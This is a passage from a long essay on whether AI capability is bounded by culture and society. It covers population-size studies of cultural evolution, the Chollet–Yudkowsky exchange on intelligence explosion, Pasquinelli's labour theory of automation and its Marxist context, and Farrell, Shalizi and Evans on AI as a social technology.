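Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, but they observe that a tool may matter as part of a larger set. People who forget how to make bowstrings lose the use of the whole bow. Tasmanians may have used bone tools to sew warm clothing, which would make the loss of the bone points part of a more serious loss. The case illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it. Henrich wrote in his original paper only that Tasmanians had lost most of the missing items "or never developed" them.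 Even the fishing that he thinks they abandoned is uncertain, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

### Larger groups in the field and the laboratory

Comparing many societies is more informative than relying on disputed evidence from one island. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tool that ten societies in Oceania used around the time of early European contact. The 1,100 people of Malekula had 13 kinds, and the 275,000 people of Hawaii had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which fits the idea that variety grows with population, but much more slowly. The pattern had exceptions, such as Tikopia, whose 1,500 people had 22 kinds while the 8,000 people of the Trobriand Islands had 19.

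In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders. The evidence from hunter-gatherers mostly does not support this relationship. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only the two on food producers supported population size. Four of the other six found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, perhaps because people who may starve if a hunt fails need better equipment.

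Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used the same or similar data, and that all of them counted the wrong population. They argue that the studies should have counted everyone who shares information, since a band of fifty foragers that often meets other bands may belong to a pool of thousands. This may be why the relationship appears on islands, where the sea makes it clearer who belongs to the population. But the objection is conveniently hard to test, because nobody has good figures for how often ancient foragers met. Vaesen and colleagues suggest a different reason for the results among farmers, which is that larger societies can support full-time specialists, such as blacksmiths, who have more time to practise. If so, societies gain from dividing up their work as well as from having more people to copy.

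In a 2013 experiment that controlled who could learn from whom, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the students watched instructions for drawing an arrowhead or a fishing net, then played 15 rounds. The net was harder to draw but earned more. At the end, 8 of the 15 groups of two were making only arrowheads, compared with 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

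Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse for their size. Derex (2014) answered in *Derex et al. reply* that an isolated player would have had about an 80% chance of making only arrowheads. If players were independent, at least one would make nets in 36% of pairs and in 97% of groups of sixteen. The observed results did not differ significantly from these predictions. Larger groups therefore kept the net mainly because more people were trying to make it, which is how Derex expected group size to work. Individual players in larger groups did slightly better, but this could easily have been chance (P = 0.11). The experiment shows that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill, but it is poor evidence that being in one makes a person more able.

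In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues found that individuals' skill depended on how many people they could learn from. Participants learned to use image-editing software from people who had just done the task, then served as models for the next generation. Skill improved steadily over ten generations when participants could study five models, but did not improve at all when they had only one. In a second experiment, which began with experts at tying knots, skill declined faster with one model than with five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five models did better than everyone with one. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, got a similar result with jigsaw puzzles, using three models instead of five.

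Having more people to learn from does not always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. Among these groups, the planes flew further over the generations only when each person saw one other person's work, and people who worked alone improved about as much. Those with more planes to study may have had too much to remember. A group can combine its members' knowledge only if someone in it can absorb that much information.

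### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

If people owe much of their ability to other people, a better brain alone may not make a machine much more capable. François Chollet, the AI researcher who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, made this argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

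Chollet first argues that a mind depends on its surroundings. He doubts that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days, and he cites reports that children who grow up without human company never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have learned to read. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve proportionally harder problems or gain proportionally more power. Chollet concludes that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit what we can do. A machine with a superhuman brain would face the same limit and probably achieve little more than a clever person.

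He also argues that no individual could build an AI system from nothing, because the work depends on books, computers, mathematics and the efforts of countless people. "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", he writes. He expects that such an AI will be no more able than a person to create something greater than itself, and that it will contribute to civilisation, which will go on improving AI.

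Chollet also argues that recursive self-improvement is not new, since civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. As knowledge grows, training takes longer, researchers specialise more narrowly, and coordination becomes harder. He expects AI to run into similar bottlenecks and progress to stay roughly linear.

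### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objects that the same argument would imply that people cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee also depends on its body and surroundings, yet a related species with a better brain has walked on the Moon. Chollet can answer that culture built the rocket and that a toddler's physical reasoning is no better than a chimpanzee's. But culture cannot be the whole difference. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several chimpanzees in their own homes, and without a human brain none came close to learning a human language. If a better brain can get so much more out of the same culture, a brain better than ours might too.

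Yudkowsky also rejects the evidence from people with high IQs. Albert Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different design could do. This seems right, and it removes most of the support for Chollet's claim that brains are no longer the bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be fifty times faster, since they would still have to wait for their computers. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is hard to believe there would be no effect.

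Chollet had also argued that no intelligence is truly general, because it is a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and useless for most others. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives heads a probability of

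(h + 1)/(h + t + 2)

after h heads and t tails. It starts at 50%, learns the bias of the first coin within a few hundred flips, and would learn a bias of 7% just as well. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails simply alternated. None of these methods would help in a world without patterns, but we do not live in one. Chollet's description of AI as extremely specialised, with Go programs and image classifiers as his examples, has also aged badly now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

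Yudkowsky disputes the claim that only a civilisation can make great advances, citing DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero. After three days of playing against itself, the program surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who voted online on each move. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their brainpower very inefficiently, mainly because speech is slow.

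The chess game is weaker evidence than it looks. Voting is a crude way to organise a team, Kasparov could read his opponents' discussions, and he had learned from generations of earlier players. AlphaGo Zero is a better example, because it shows that one system can surpass what a whole society has learned about a problem. But each game of Go gives a clear result within moments, whereas someone designing a better AI system may have to train it for weeks to find out whether the design works.

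Henrich's equation shows which human limits machines would share. People need a large population to keep difficult skills because they copy them imperfectly. A computer can copy a program perfectly, so α is zero and a single copy is enough to keep the skill. However, perfect copying also makes β zero, so nothing improves. Machines still need new variations and a way to tell which are better. They can generate and test variations quickly in Go or mathematics, but not in medicine, where trials are slow.

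Today's language models also owe their abilities to human society, and Evans and colleagues call them "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The weak version of the thesis is therefore true of language models as well as people. It does not imply a limit on what the models can do, just as a student who learned mathematics from a teacher can still prove something new.

Chollet's claim about science is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, not linearly. That is true, but an economy can grow exponentially while each discovery in physics takes more work than the last. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, and blames bureaucracy and the need for every new researcher to learn from scratch. Machines could escape those problems, but if discoveries are becoming harder mainly because scientists have already made the easy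 ones, machines will find them harder too.

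## The case that AI is mechanised labour

A group can often do more when its members divide up the work, as Hutchins's sailors did. The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli defends the labour theory of automation, which holds that engineers design machines by copying such divisions of work. He argues that AI is the latest such machine. If the theory is correct, AI came from mechanising work that people had already organised, and owes little to discoveries about the nature of intelligence. The theory dates from the eighteenth century, and some of its best evidence comes from a set of mathematical tables.

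### Pins and logarithms

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory. He thought that an untrained man working alone might not make twenty pins a day, but that ten men who split the work into separate operations could make 48,000. He gave three reasons: practice made each man quicker, nobody lost time changing tasks, and dividing work led people to invent machines. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) quotes Smith's remark that the invention of machines "seems to have been originally owing to the division of labour". Smith's example was a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and tied it to another part of the engine so that he could go and play.

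The French engineer Gaspard de Prony applied Smith's idea to arithmetic. In 1791 he began work on new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with the decimal system of the French Revolution. As Daston (2017) recounts in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, he decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". He could do this because of the method of differences, which replaces difficult calculations with additions. The formula x² + x + 41 is a simple example:

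| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |

A first difference is the gap between consecutive values, and a second difference is the gap between consecutive first differences. Here the second difference is always 2. Adding 2 to the latest first difference, 6, gives 8, and adding 8 to the latest value, 53, gives the next value, 61. The one after that is 61 + 10, or 71. Anyone who can add can continue the table for ever without multiplying or knowing the formula.

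This works because the gap between the values for x and x + 1 is 2x + 2, which grows by 2 at every step. Art of Problem Solving's *Highlights from Math History Charles Babbage and His Difference Engine* explains that the differences of any polynomial become constant, after two rounds for a formula with x² and three for one with x³. Logarithms do not follow a polynomial, but a polynomial can approximate them extremely closely over a short stretch, so a skilled person can work out new starting numbers every so often and leave the rest to people who add. De Prony's staff calculated new starting numbers at intervals of two hundred.

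In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony describes dividing his staff into three sections. Four or five excellent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators turned these into starting numbers and instructions, and checked the results. Sixty to eighty others did the adding and subtracting, and few knew much more arithmetic than that. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers he considered least intelligent.

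### Babbage's engine and his two principles

The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do the work of the third section. He told the president of the Royal Society in *Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy* (1822) that he had built a small engine and used it to calculate values of x² + x + 41. It produced thirty values in two and a half minutes, and once the numbers reached four digits it was at least as fast as a friend writing them down. He estimated that a full-sized engine would cut the number of people needed to produce tables like de Prony's from 96 to 12.

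The engine followed the same procedure as the clerks. It held one number from each column of the table, added the second difference to the first, and then added the result to the last value. According to the Computer History Museum's *How it Works*, Babbage's later design had room for seven differences and 31-digit values. The British government paid for much of the work on the first engine but gave up in 1842, when Babbage had finished only a small part.

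Babbage drew two principles from de Prony's tables and his own visits to factories. The first, the labour theory of automation, is that dividing a job into simple steps suggests a tool for each step, and a machine is a set of such tools driven by a single source of power. The second is that dividing a job lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each part requires.

Babbage applied the second principle to pin-making in 1832. A pound of pins took about 7.7 hours of labour, shared among ten people. The man who tinned the pins earned 72 pence a day, while the women who put on the heads, which took more than half the time, earned 15. The labour cost just under 13 pence in all. A single worker able to do every job would have to earn the tinner's wage throughout, so the same pound would cost 46 pence, even if he worked just as fast. That is 3.6 times as much, though Babbage gave the ratio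 as three and three quarters. The saving comes from paying most people less, whereas Smith's savings came from getting more work done in the same time.

Babbage's own examples also suggest that engineers copy workers only up to a point. In English workshops, people made pinheads by winding wire into a spiral, cutting off two turns at a time and hammering each piece onto a pin. An American machine that Babbage described instead squeezed the end of the pin's own wire into a head. He thought that workmen were good at inventing simple tools, but that few had the knowledge of machinery and technical drawing needed to combine those tools into a machine.

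The tables are ambiguous evidence too. Mathematicians had used differences to make tables since the seventeenth century, long before de Prony divided the work among clerks. The clerks and Babbage's engine both used this method, so the engine might have had the same design without the clerks. De Prony certainly gave Babbage the idea that calculation could be factory work, but this does not show that the division of labour determined how the engine worked.

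Machines have also changed how people divide their work. Daston gives the example of the British Nautical Almanac, which published tables for navigators and introduced calculating machines around 1930. Before then, the superintendent could ask one man to work out the Moon's transits and receive the finished table four or five months later. With the machines, he had to split the job among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The machines often used methods that people had never been taught. One multiplied by treating numbers as polynomials in powers of ten.

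### Marx's general intellect and collective worker

Karl Marx read Babbage carefully and adopted both principles. In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he accepted Babbage's definition of a machine and added that the simple tools a machine combines are products of the division of labour. He explained the Industrial Revolution in the same way. Steam engines had existed since the late seventeenth century without causing an industrial revolution. Workshops needed more power than people could supply only once they had machines that drove many tools at once, and this need led to better steam engines.

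In the winter of 1857–58, during a financial crisis, Marx wrote the notebooks now known as the *Grundrisse*. In a passage about machinery, he wrote that general social knowledge had become "a direct force of production", and he called this knowledge, in English, the "general intellect". In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, Pasquinelli traces the phrase to the socialist William Thompson, who warned in 1824 that knowledge could be detached from workers and turned against them.

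Marx argued that capitalists measure wealth in hours of labour, yet keep trying to reduce the hours that production takes. He predicted that once output depended mainly on science and machinery, hours of labour would no longer be a sensible measure of wealth, and he thought this could destroy the foundation of capitalism.

In *Capital* (1867), Marx dropped the phrase and the prediction. He wrote instead about the "collective worker", meaning all the specialised workers in a factory considered as one. One job needs strength, another skill and another close attention. No individual has all of these to the same degree, but the collective worker does, because the factory gives each job to somebody suited to it.

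Pasquinelli thinks Marx replaced the general intellect with the collective worker partly for political reasons. Socialists who celebrated mental labour tended to celebrate the gifted artisan or inventor, and Marx did not want to put skilled workers above the rest. Education and knowledge were also national causes, so they were hard to use in a campaign for one class. And "general intellect" was vague, whereas anyone could walk into a factory and see how the collective worker was organised.

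There was also an economic reason. By the time he wrote *Capital*, Marx had a theory of how capitalism could absorb new knowledge. Surplus value is what workers produce beyond the value of their wages. Suppose they work ten hours a day and cover their wages in five, leaving five for the employer. If machines halve the labour needed to make the food and clothes that workers buy, workers can cover their wages in two and a half hours and keep the same standard of living. The employer then gets seven and a half hours from the same ten-hour day. Marx called this gain relative surplus value. The Marx scholar Michael Heinrich finds an implicit criticism of the earlier prediction in this part of *Capital*.

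This account is plausible, though Pasquinelli has to infer Marx's motives. Marx also qualified the labour theory in the *Grundrisse*, where he wrote that in advanced industry, engineers may design machines directly from the laws of mechanics and chemistry, and that "invention then becomes a business". He did not think most machinery had arisen this way, but the passage describes an AI laboratory quite well. A Marxist could therefore accept the labour theory for the power loom and still doubt it for neural networks.

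### Pasquinelli's argument about AI

Pasquinelli extended the theory to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). The conclusion, which e-flux has published separately, starts from the claim that labour has its own logic, because people who work together develop rules and sequences before any scientist describes them. Hutchins's sailors, who improvised after their compass failed, would be a good example.

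Pasquinelli then argues that machines imitate this organisation. An assembly line resembles a list of if–then rules, and so do the early AI programs that Dreyfus attacked. But no such list could cover a whole market or society, where huge numbers of people adjust to one another. He thinks researchers turned to neural networks because they needed to model such systems, which organise themselves without central instructions.

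An employer who pays separately for each skill has to rank skills and the people who have them. Around 1900, psychologists such as Alfred Binet and Charles Spearman began to do this for mental abilities by testing people and analysing the scores, a field known as psychometrics. Spearman's "general intelligence" was a statistic he derived from such scores.

Finally, according to Pasquinelli, neural networks automated these statistics. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early network called the perceptron in 1957, knew the methods of psychometrics from his training. A perceptron receives a series of numbers x₁ to xₙ, such as the brightness of each point in an image, and answers "yes" if

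w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

The weights w determine how much each number counts, and θ is a threshold. An examiner uses the same formula when combining marks for vocabulary, arithmetic and memory into one score and setting a pass mark. But the perceptron changes its weights when it gets an answer wrong, so nobody has to choose them.

Rosenblatt's training makes the connection credible, but the shared formula adds little support. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre, one of the mathematicians in de Prony's first section, published a method for fitting weights to data, which he wanted for calculating the orbits of comets. Psychologists borrowed much of their mathematics from astronomy, so Pasquinelli's reasoning would equally imply that neural networks automated the study of comets.

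Pasquinelli concludes that today's large models are the closest anyone has come to mechanising the general intellect, because they learn from records of what so many people know and do. Earlier engineers had to design a different machine for each job, whereas one model can learn to translate, describe pictures or control a robot arm. He calls this "the automation of automation", because the training process now does the work of designing the machine.

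### Four kinds of theory

In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli admits that the division of labour is only part of the explanation, and sorts theories of automation into four groups. Among them, standpoint theories explain automation by social conflict. Marx, for example, thought one could write a history of the inventions that employers had used since 1830 as weapons against workers' revolts. Labour theories, such as Babbage's, trace the design of machines to the way people divide their work. Metric theories attribute new machines to ways of measuring work. Babbage, for example, modelled his engine on the clock, which factories already used to time workers.

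According to value theories, capitalists choose the available inventions that raise profits. Andreas Malm's history of British cotton mills is an example. Malm argues that steam replaced water power because mills with steam engines could move to towns, where owners could impose regular hours on their workers, and not because steam was cheaper or more productive.

Pasquinelli wants to unite all four in a single theory. This looks feasible because they mostly answer different questions. Malm, for example, can explain why mill owners bought steam engines, while Babbage can explain a machine's design. For AI, however, the labour theory has to explain the design by itself, and reviewers have found the book least convincing on this point.

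### What the reviewers doubt

Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, complains that the second half of the book becomes a history of ideas. It describes how Rosenblatt and others thought about perception and self-organisation, but doesn't show concretely how relations between workers and employers drove the development of AI. Tarnoff (2025), in *The Labor Theory of AI*, similarly objects that the book moves halfway through from Victorian factories to American AI researchers of the mid-twentieth century, and never examines closely how computers have changed work since they were invented.

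Tarnoff also thinks Pasquinelli exaggerates the importance of controlling workers. Governments paid for the first electronic computers in the 1940s to break codes, aim artillery and build the hydrogen bomb. Pasquinelli has a partial answer, since a machine can have a military purpose and still take its procedure from human labour. The US Army financed ENIAC, one of these computers, to calculate artillery tables that large teams of people, many of them women, were already calculating with desk calculators. This fits Babbage's first principle very well, but it does not support the broader claim that AI is mainly a way of increasing employers' power.

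The book's title refers to the factory owner's ability to survey all the work at once, which Pasquinelli thinks AI now provides. Tarnoff replies that neural networks are opaque even to the companies that own them. De Prony could have checked any clerk's sheet line by line, but no manager can follow the billions of operations behind a chatbot's answer. An employer can still use such a system to monitor staff without understanding it, but it is hard to call the system a copy of the master's knowledge of the work.

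Daston, whose research Pasquinelli draws on, doubts that calculating machines led to AI. Once machines could calculate, people decided that calculation did not require intelligence, rather than that the machines were intelligent, and talented mental calculators ended up in vaudeville shows. Daston argues that AI became conceivable only after people had changed their ideas of both calculation and intelligence, and that the two histories look like one only in hindsight.

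### Whether origins set limits

Even if Pasquinelli's history were entirely correct, it would not follow that AI can do only what workers have done. Babbage's first engine could only tabulate by repeated addition. His next design, the Analytical Engine, would have been a universal machine, given enough storage. Both came from the same project to mechanise mental labour, so their different limits must come from how they worked. To show that AI has a limit, one would have to find it in today's systems or the data they learn from.

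It is also unclear whether the theory applies to tasks that nobody has divided. De Prony's clerks could do their work only because mathematicians had already reduced it to steps. But driving relies on tacit knowledge, and a neural network can learn some of the skill from recordings of drivers without anyone first breaking it into parts.

Pasquinelli argues that training a network finds a structure in driving that a machine can reproduce, as de Prony's second section did for logarithms. The phrase "automation of automation" is meant to cover this. The comparison is illuminating, but it changes the theory. Babbage held that people divide the work first and build the machine afterwards. If training can find that structure without people dividing the work first, Babbage's first principle is reduced to the claim that machines imitate human work.

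Even this has exceptions, such as AlphaZero, which had no human games of Go to imitate. Pasquinelli could answer that Go positions also have a structure, since he says in the lecture that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large". But if every kind of structure counts as a division of labour, no machine could be a counterexample, and the theory no longer implies anything about what machines can or cannot do. I think the narrower version is more valuable, even though it is false of some AI systems, because it explains a good deal about Babbage's engine, the artillery computers and the many current systems that learn from records of people at work.

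Pasquinelli's phrase "automation of automation" resembles Good's expectation that machines would take over the design of machines, but Pasquinelli means something more modest, because people still write the training algorithms and choose the data. His theory gives no reason why AI systems could not take over those jobs as well, and if they did, the phrase would describe recursive self-improvement.

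### Capitalism without workers

Another Marxist objection to Kurzweil is that people won't necessarily use a machine just because it can do a job. An essay in the Marxist journal Insurgent Notes accuses him of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops in its own direction and determines how society changes. In Marx's view, employers compare the cost of a machine with the cost of the labour it would replace, so low wages can delay automation.

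The Nautical Almanac's accounts illustrate this. In 1928 its superintendent wanted to rent a punched-card machine to calculate the Moon's positions. The first year would cost £607, including the wages of the women who would punch the cards, against £500 for the old method. New machines eventually cut the office's costs by at least a fifth, partly because the office could employ lower-paid staff. The objection therefore casts more doubt on Kurzweil's dates than on the outcome he predicts, because if computing keeps getting cheaper, it will at some point undercut even low wages.

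Marxists disagree about what would happen if machines replaced nearly everyone. The argument turns on Marx's formula for the rate of profit:

p = s / (c + v)

Marx believed that only human labour creates new value, while a machine passes on its own cost to the product. His rate of profit is s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machinery and materials, and v is spending on wages. If c, v and s are all 50, the rate of profit is 50%. If automation raises c to 90 and lowers v to 10, and workers still produce twice the value of their wages, then s is 10 and the rate of profit falls to 10%. With no workers, s is zero. A single firm can still gain by automating before its competitors do, so capitalists would keep automating even if it hurt them all in the end.

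The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel concluded in the 1970s that full automation is the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism. Pasquinelli quotes him with approval but, instead of a final collapse, expects cycles in which AI replaces some workers, new kinds of work appear, and profits recover until the market is saturated. He also argues that automation always depends on living labour, since AI models need a steady supply of new material from people.

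Other Marxists doubt that automation is the main problem. Aaron Benanav and Jason E. Smith argue that people lack good jobs because investment and growth have slowed, not because robots have taken their work. Matthew Cole replies that this replaces technological determinism with economic determinism. He prefers a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines displace workers but also create new tasks for people and lower prices, which increases demand. Employment has recovered this way many times, but it would stop doing so if AI could also do the new tasks more cheaply than people. Past recoveries are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a machine with general abilities.

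Some Marxists defend the opposite view from Mandel's. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether an AI with all of a worker's abilities could create value as a worker does. If it could, capitalism might continue without people. The usual Marxist reply is that workers sell their labour for a wage, whereas a company owns its machines, as it might own a horse. But this is a difference in legal status, and it is not obvious why that should determine whether the work creates value.

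Marx's formula for the rate of profit, s/(c + v), cannot settle the dispute. Marx measures the value of machinery by the labour needed to make it, so if robots build the robots, c (constant capital) shrinks along with v (wages) and s (surplus value). In an economy where nobody had worked for a long time, all three would be close to zero, and the rate of profit would approach 0/0, which has no definite value. The theory would no longer apply, so it could not predict whether the owners of the machines would prosper.

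Mandel's limit could still matter before that point, because investors might stop paying for AI research if profits fell far enough, which would be what Chalmers calls a defeater. But governments also pay for research, as they did in the 1940s. And an economy run by machines would be just as automated even if Marxists did not consider it capitalist.

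## The case that AI is a social technology and the singularity is already history

Pasquinelli compares AI to machines in a factory. Other critics compare it to institutions, such as markets and the civil service, that process more information than any one person could. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans class large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and democracy. They argue that it is a mistake to ask whether the models are, or will soon become, intelligent agents.

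Cultural technologies such as print change how people pass on knowledge, while social technologies such as markets organise relations among people at scale. According to the paper, large models do both, and AI might help to transform society as much as print, markets and bureaucracies did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

### Prices and other lossy summaries

No one can follow a modern society in all its detail, so people rely on simplified representations of it. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call these coarse-grainings. The standard example is the market price, as the economist Friedrich Hayek described it.

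Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − p tonnes of tin and sellers offer p − 20. The two amounts are equal at a price of 60. If a mine closes and sellers offer only p − 40, the price rises to 70. If the mine stays open but somebody invents a new use for tin and buyers want 120 − p, the price also rises to 70. Either way, a firm that makes cans learns that it should use less tin, and it does not need to know why. It could not work out the reason from the price alone, because both events lead to the same price. The price is therefore a lossy summary, meaning that it leaves out information that nobody can recover from it.

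The missing information may be important. Market prices do not include the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds it through a tax. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

Some people also gain from a simplification at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought grain of different grades and mixed in just enough good grain to get the rest into a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI, and think these conflicts may be even harder to put into words because nobody knows exactly what a model's internal summaries leave out.

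### How a model relates its user to other writers

A language model is a summary of text in the same sense. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes it as a probability model. It gives a probability for each possible next word, given the words before it, so the probability of a whole text is

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

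Training adjusts the model to make text that people have written as probable as possible. A prompt supplies the opening words, and the model draws the rest from the probabilities it has learned. Most prompts are new, so the model has to treat similar contexts alike. This lets it give sensible answers to questions nobody has asked, but it also means ignoring some differences between contexts, which is one reason the model is a lossy summary of its training text.

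Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is therefore drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, people who wrote other kinds of letter, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The user sees only a machine, much as a shopper sees a price and not the people behind it. Researchers with access to the model and its training text can partly trace an answer back to the documents that influenced it. Shalizi compares such models to a library's card catalogue, which also put readers in touch with other minds. He thinks worrying about models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about catalogues "going feral".

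Shalizi also retells a story from the beginnings of AI. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. They wrote each part of the program on an index card and gave the cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who followed the instructions and proved the theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show how hard it can be to tell an organisation from an information-processing system. It also slightly weakens his case, because a computer later ran the program without these people.

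### The Industrial Revolution as the singularity

Long before chatbots, Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity had already happened. He meant the Industrial Revolution, which he considered "over by the close of 1918". He lists the features that people expect of a singularity and writes "Check" beside each. He names historical examples only for the vast inhuman systems, but the others are easy to supply:

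| Shalizi's feature | In the forecasts | In the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth that nobody can predict far ahead | Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" | Steam, railways, electricity |
| A disorienting change in human life | Von Neumann's end of human affairs as we know them | The move from villages to industrial cities |
| The end of old limits of space and time | Kurzweil's minds that outgrow the body | Railways and the telegraph |
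| Fusion of people and machines | Kurzweil's brains connected to the cloud | Factory hands who keep pace with machinery |
| Vast inhuman systems that process information | Vinge's networks that "wake up" | Markets and bureaucracies |
| A drive in those systems to expand | Superintelligence that spreads beyond the Earth | Markets and states that absorb more of the world |

Later versions of the thesis drop the end date. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), writes of a "Slow Singularity" that is still unfolding, and the 2026 essay treats AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". Dropping the end date makes it easier to fit AI into the thesis but makes the thesis harder to test, because a transformation with no end can include any new technology.

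The analogy with the Industrial Revolution works well for two of the three claims about a singularity. Technology did accelerate, and nobody in 1750 could have foreseen the world of 1918. But Good's claim that machines will design better machines has no real counterpart in that period. People designed every steam engine, although there was some feedback, because the engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for more engines.

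Markets and bureaucracies also need people to run them, since there are no prices without traders. Farrell and colleagues similarly write that social technologies would have no effect without individuals who can form new beliefs and goals. If AI could do that part too, the history of markets and the recovery of employment after earlier waves of automation would be poor guides to its effects. The Industrial Revolution offers little evidence about what AI will be able to do.

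### AI and bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi apply their view in most detail to government. Officials have to carry out orders, but they also have to choose between goals that can't be measured on the same scale. In the 1930s, for example, America's Work Projects Administration had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy. No algorithm can find the best balance until someone decides how much each goal matters. Farrell and Shalizi write that people who expect AGI often picture a bureaucracy only as a chain of command that garbles its leader's orders, and imagine that AI would carry them out exactly.

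They also expect AI to do badly with unusual cases, because developers train models for good average performance. Suppose 98% of benefit claims are of common kinds. One system decides 97% of the common claims correctly but only 40% of the unusual ones, while another decides 95% of the common claims and 90% of the unusual ones correctly. The first system has the higher overall accuracy, 95.9% against 94.9%, so anyone who looks only at the average will prefer it, even though it gets most unusual claims wrong. An official can rethink the rule when a case is strange, whereas a model may apply the usual pattern with high confidence.

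Both problems are real, but human officials also overlook things and have no formula for weighing jobs against growth. An AI system could therefore lose information and still do the work better than they do. The argument is strongest against the hope that AI could make politics unnecessary, since somebody would still have to decide what the government should aim for. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear.

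### Where Evans's two papers conflict

James Evans co-wrote the *Science* paper and, a year later, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. In the later paper, he and his colleagues do expect an intelligence explosion, but a plural and social one. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, so that most minds would be non-biological. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and the copies could do the same. Intelligence would grow like a city, without a single mind at the centre.

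Both papers hold that models are built from what people have written, reject the picture of one superintelligent machine, and suggest getting different AI systems to debate one another. They disagree about whether AI systems are agents. The *Science* paper treats people as the agents and the model as a medium between them, as a price is between buyers and sellers, while the 2026 paper counts AI systems as agents too.

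The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The *Science* paper says that large models are not "primarily" agents, but allows that artificial agents are possible in principle. The 2026 paper is mostly about agents that developers build from models. But it also finds a society of debating perspectives inside individual reasoning models, and says that in a very real sense the intelligence explosion "is already here". The *Science* paper, by contrast, calls discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Evans may have changed his mind, but he can't consistently hold both positions in full.

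Perhaps something can be both a social technology and an agent. A company coordinates the knowledge of thousands of people, and it also pursues goals, signs contracts and gets sued. The 2026 paper credits corporations and states with collective agency, while the *Science* paper treats talk of such agency mainly as a habit that helps people think about large systems. If a company can be both, then proving that AI is a social technology does not rule out that it is also an agent.

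An intelligence explosion could also involve many machines, since Good's argument works equally well if a million of them design their successors together. And a trillion agents might not be very diverse. If most were copies of a few companies' models, a debate among them would correct fewer errors than one among the same number of people.

### Scaling and the agents of 2026

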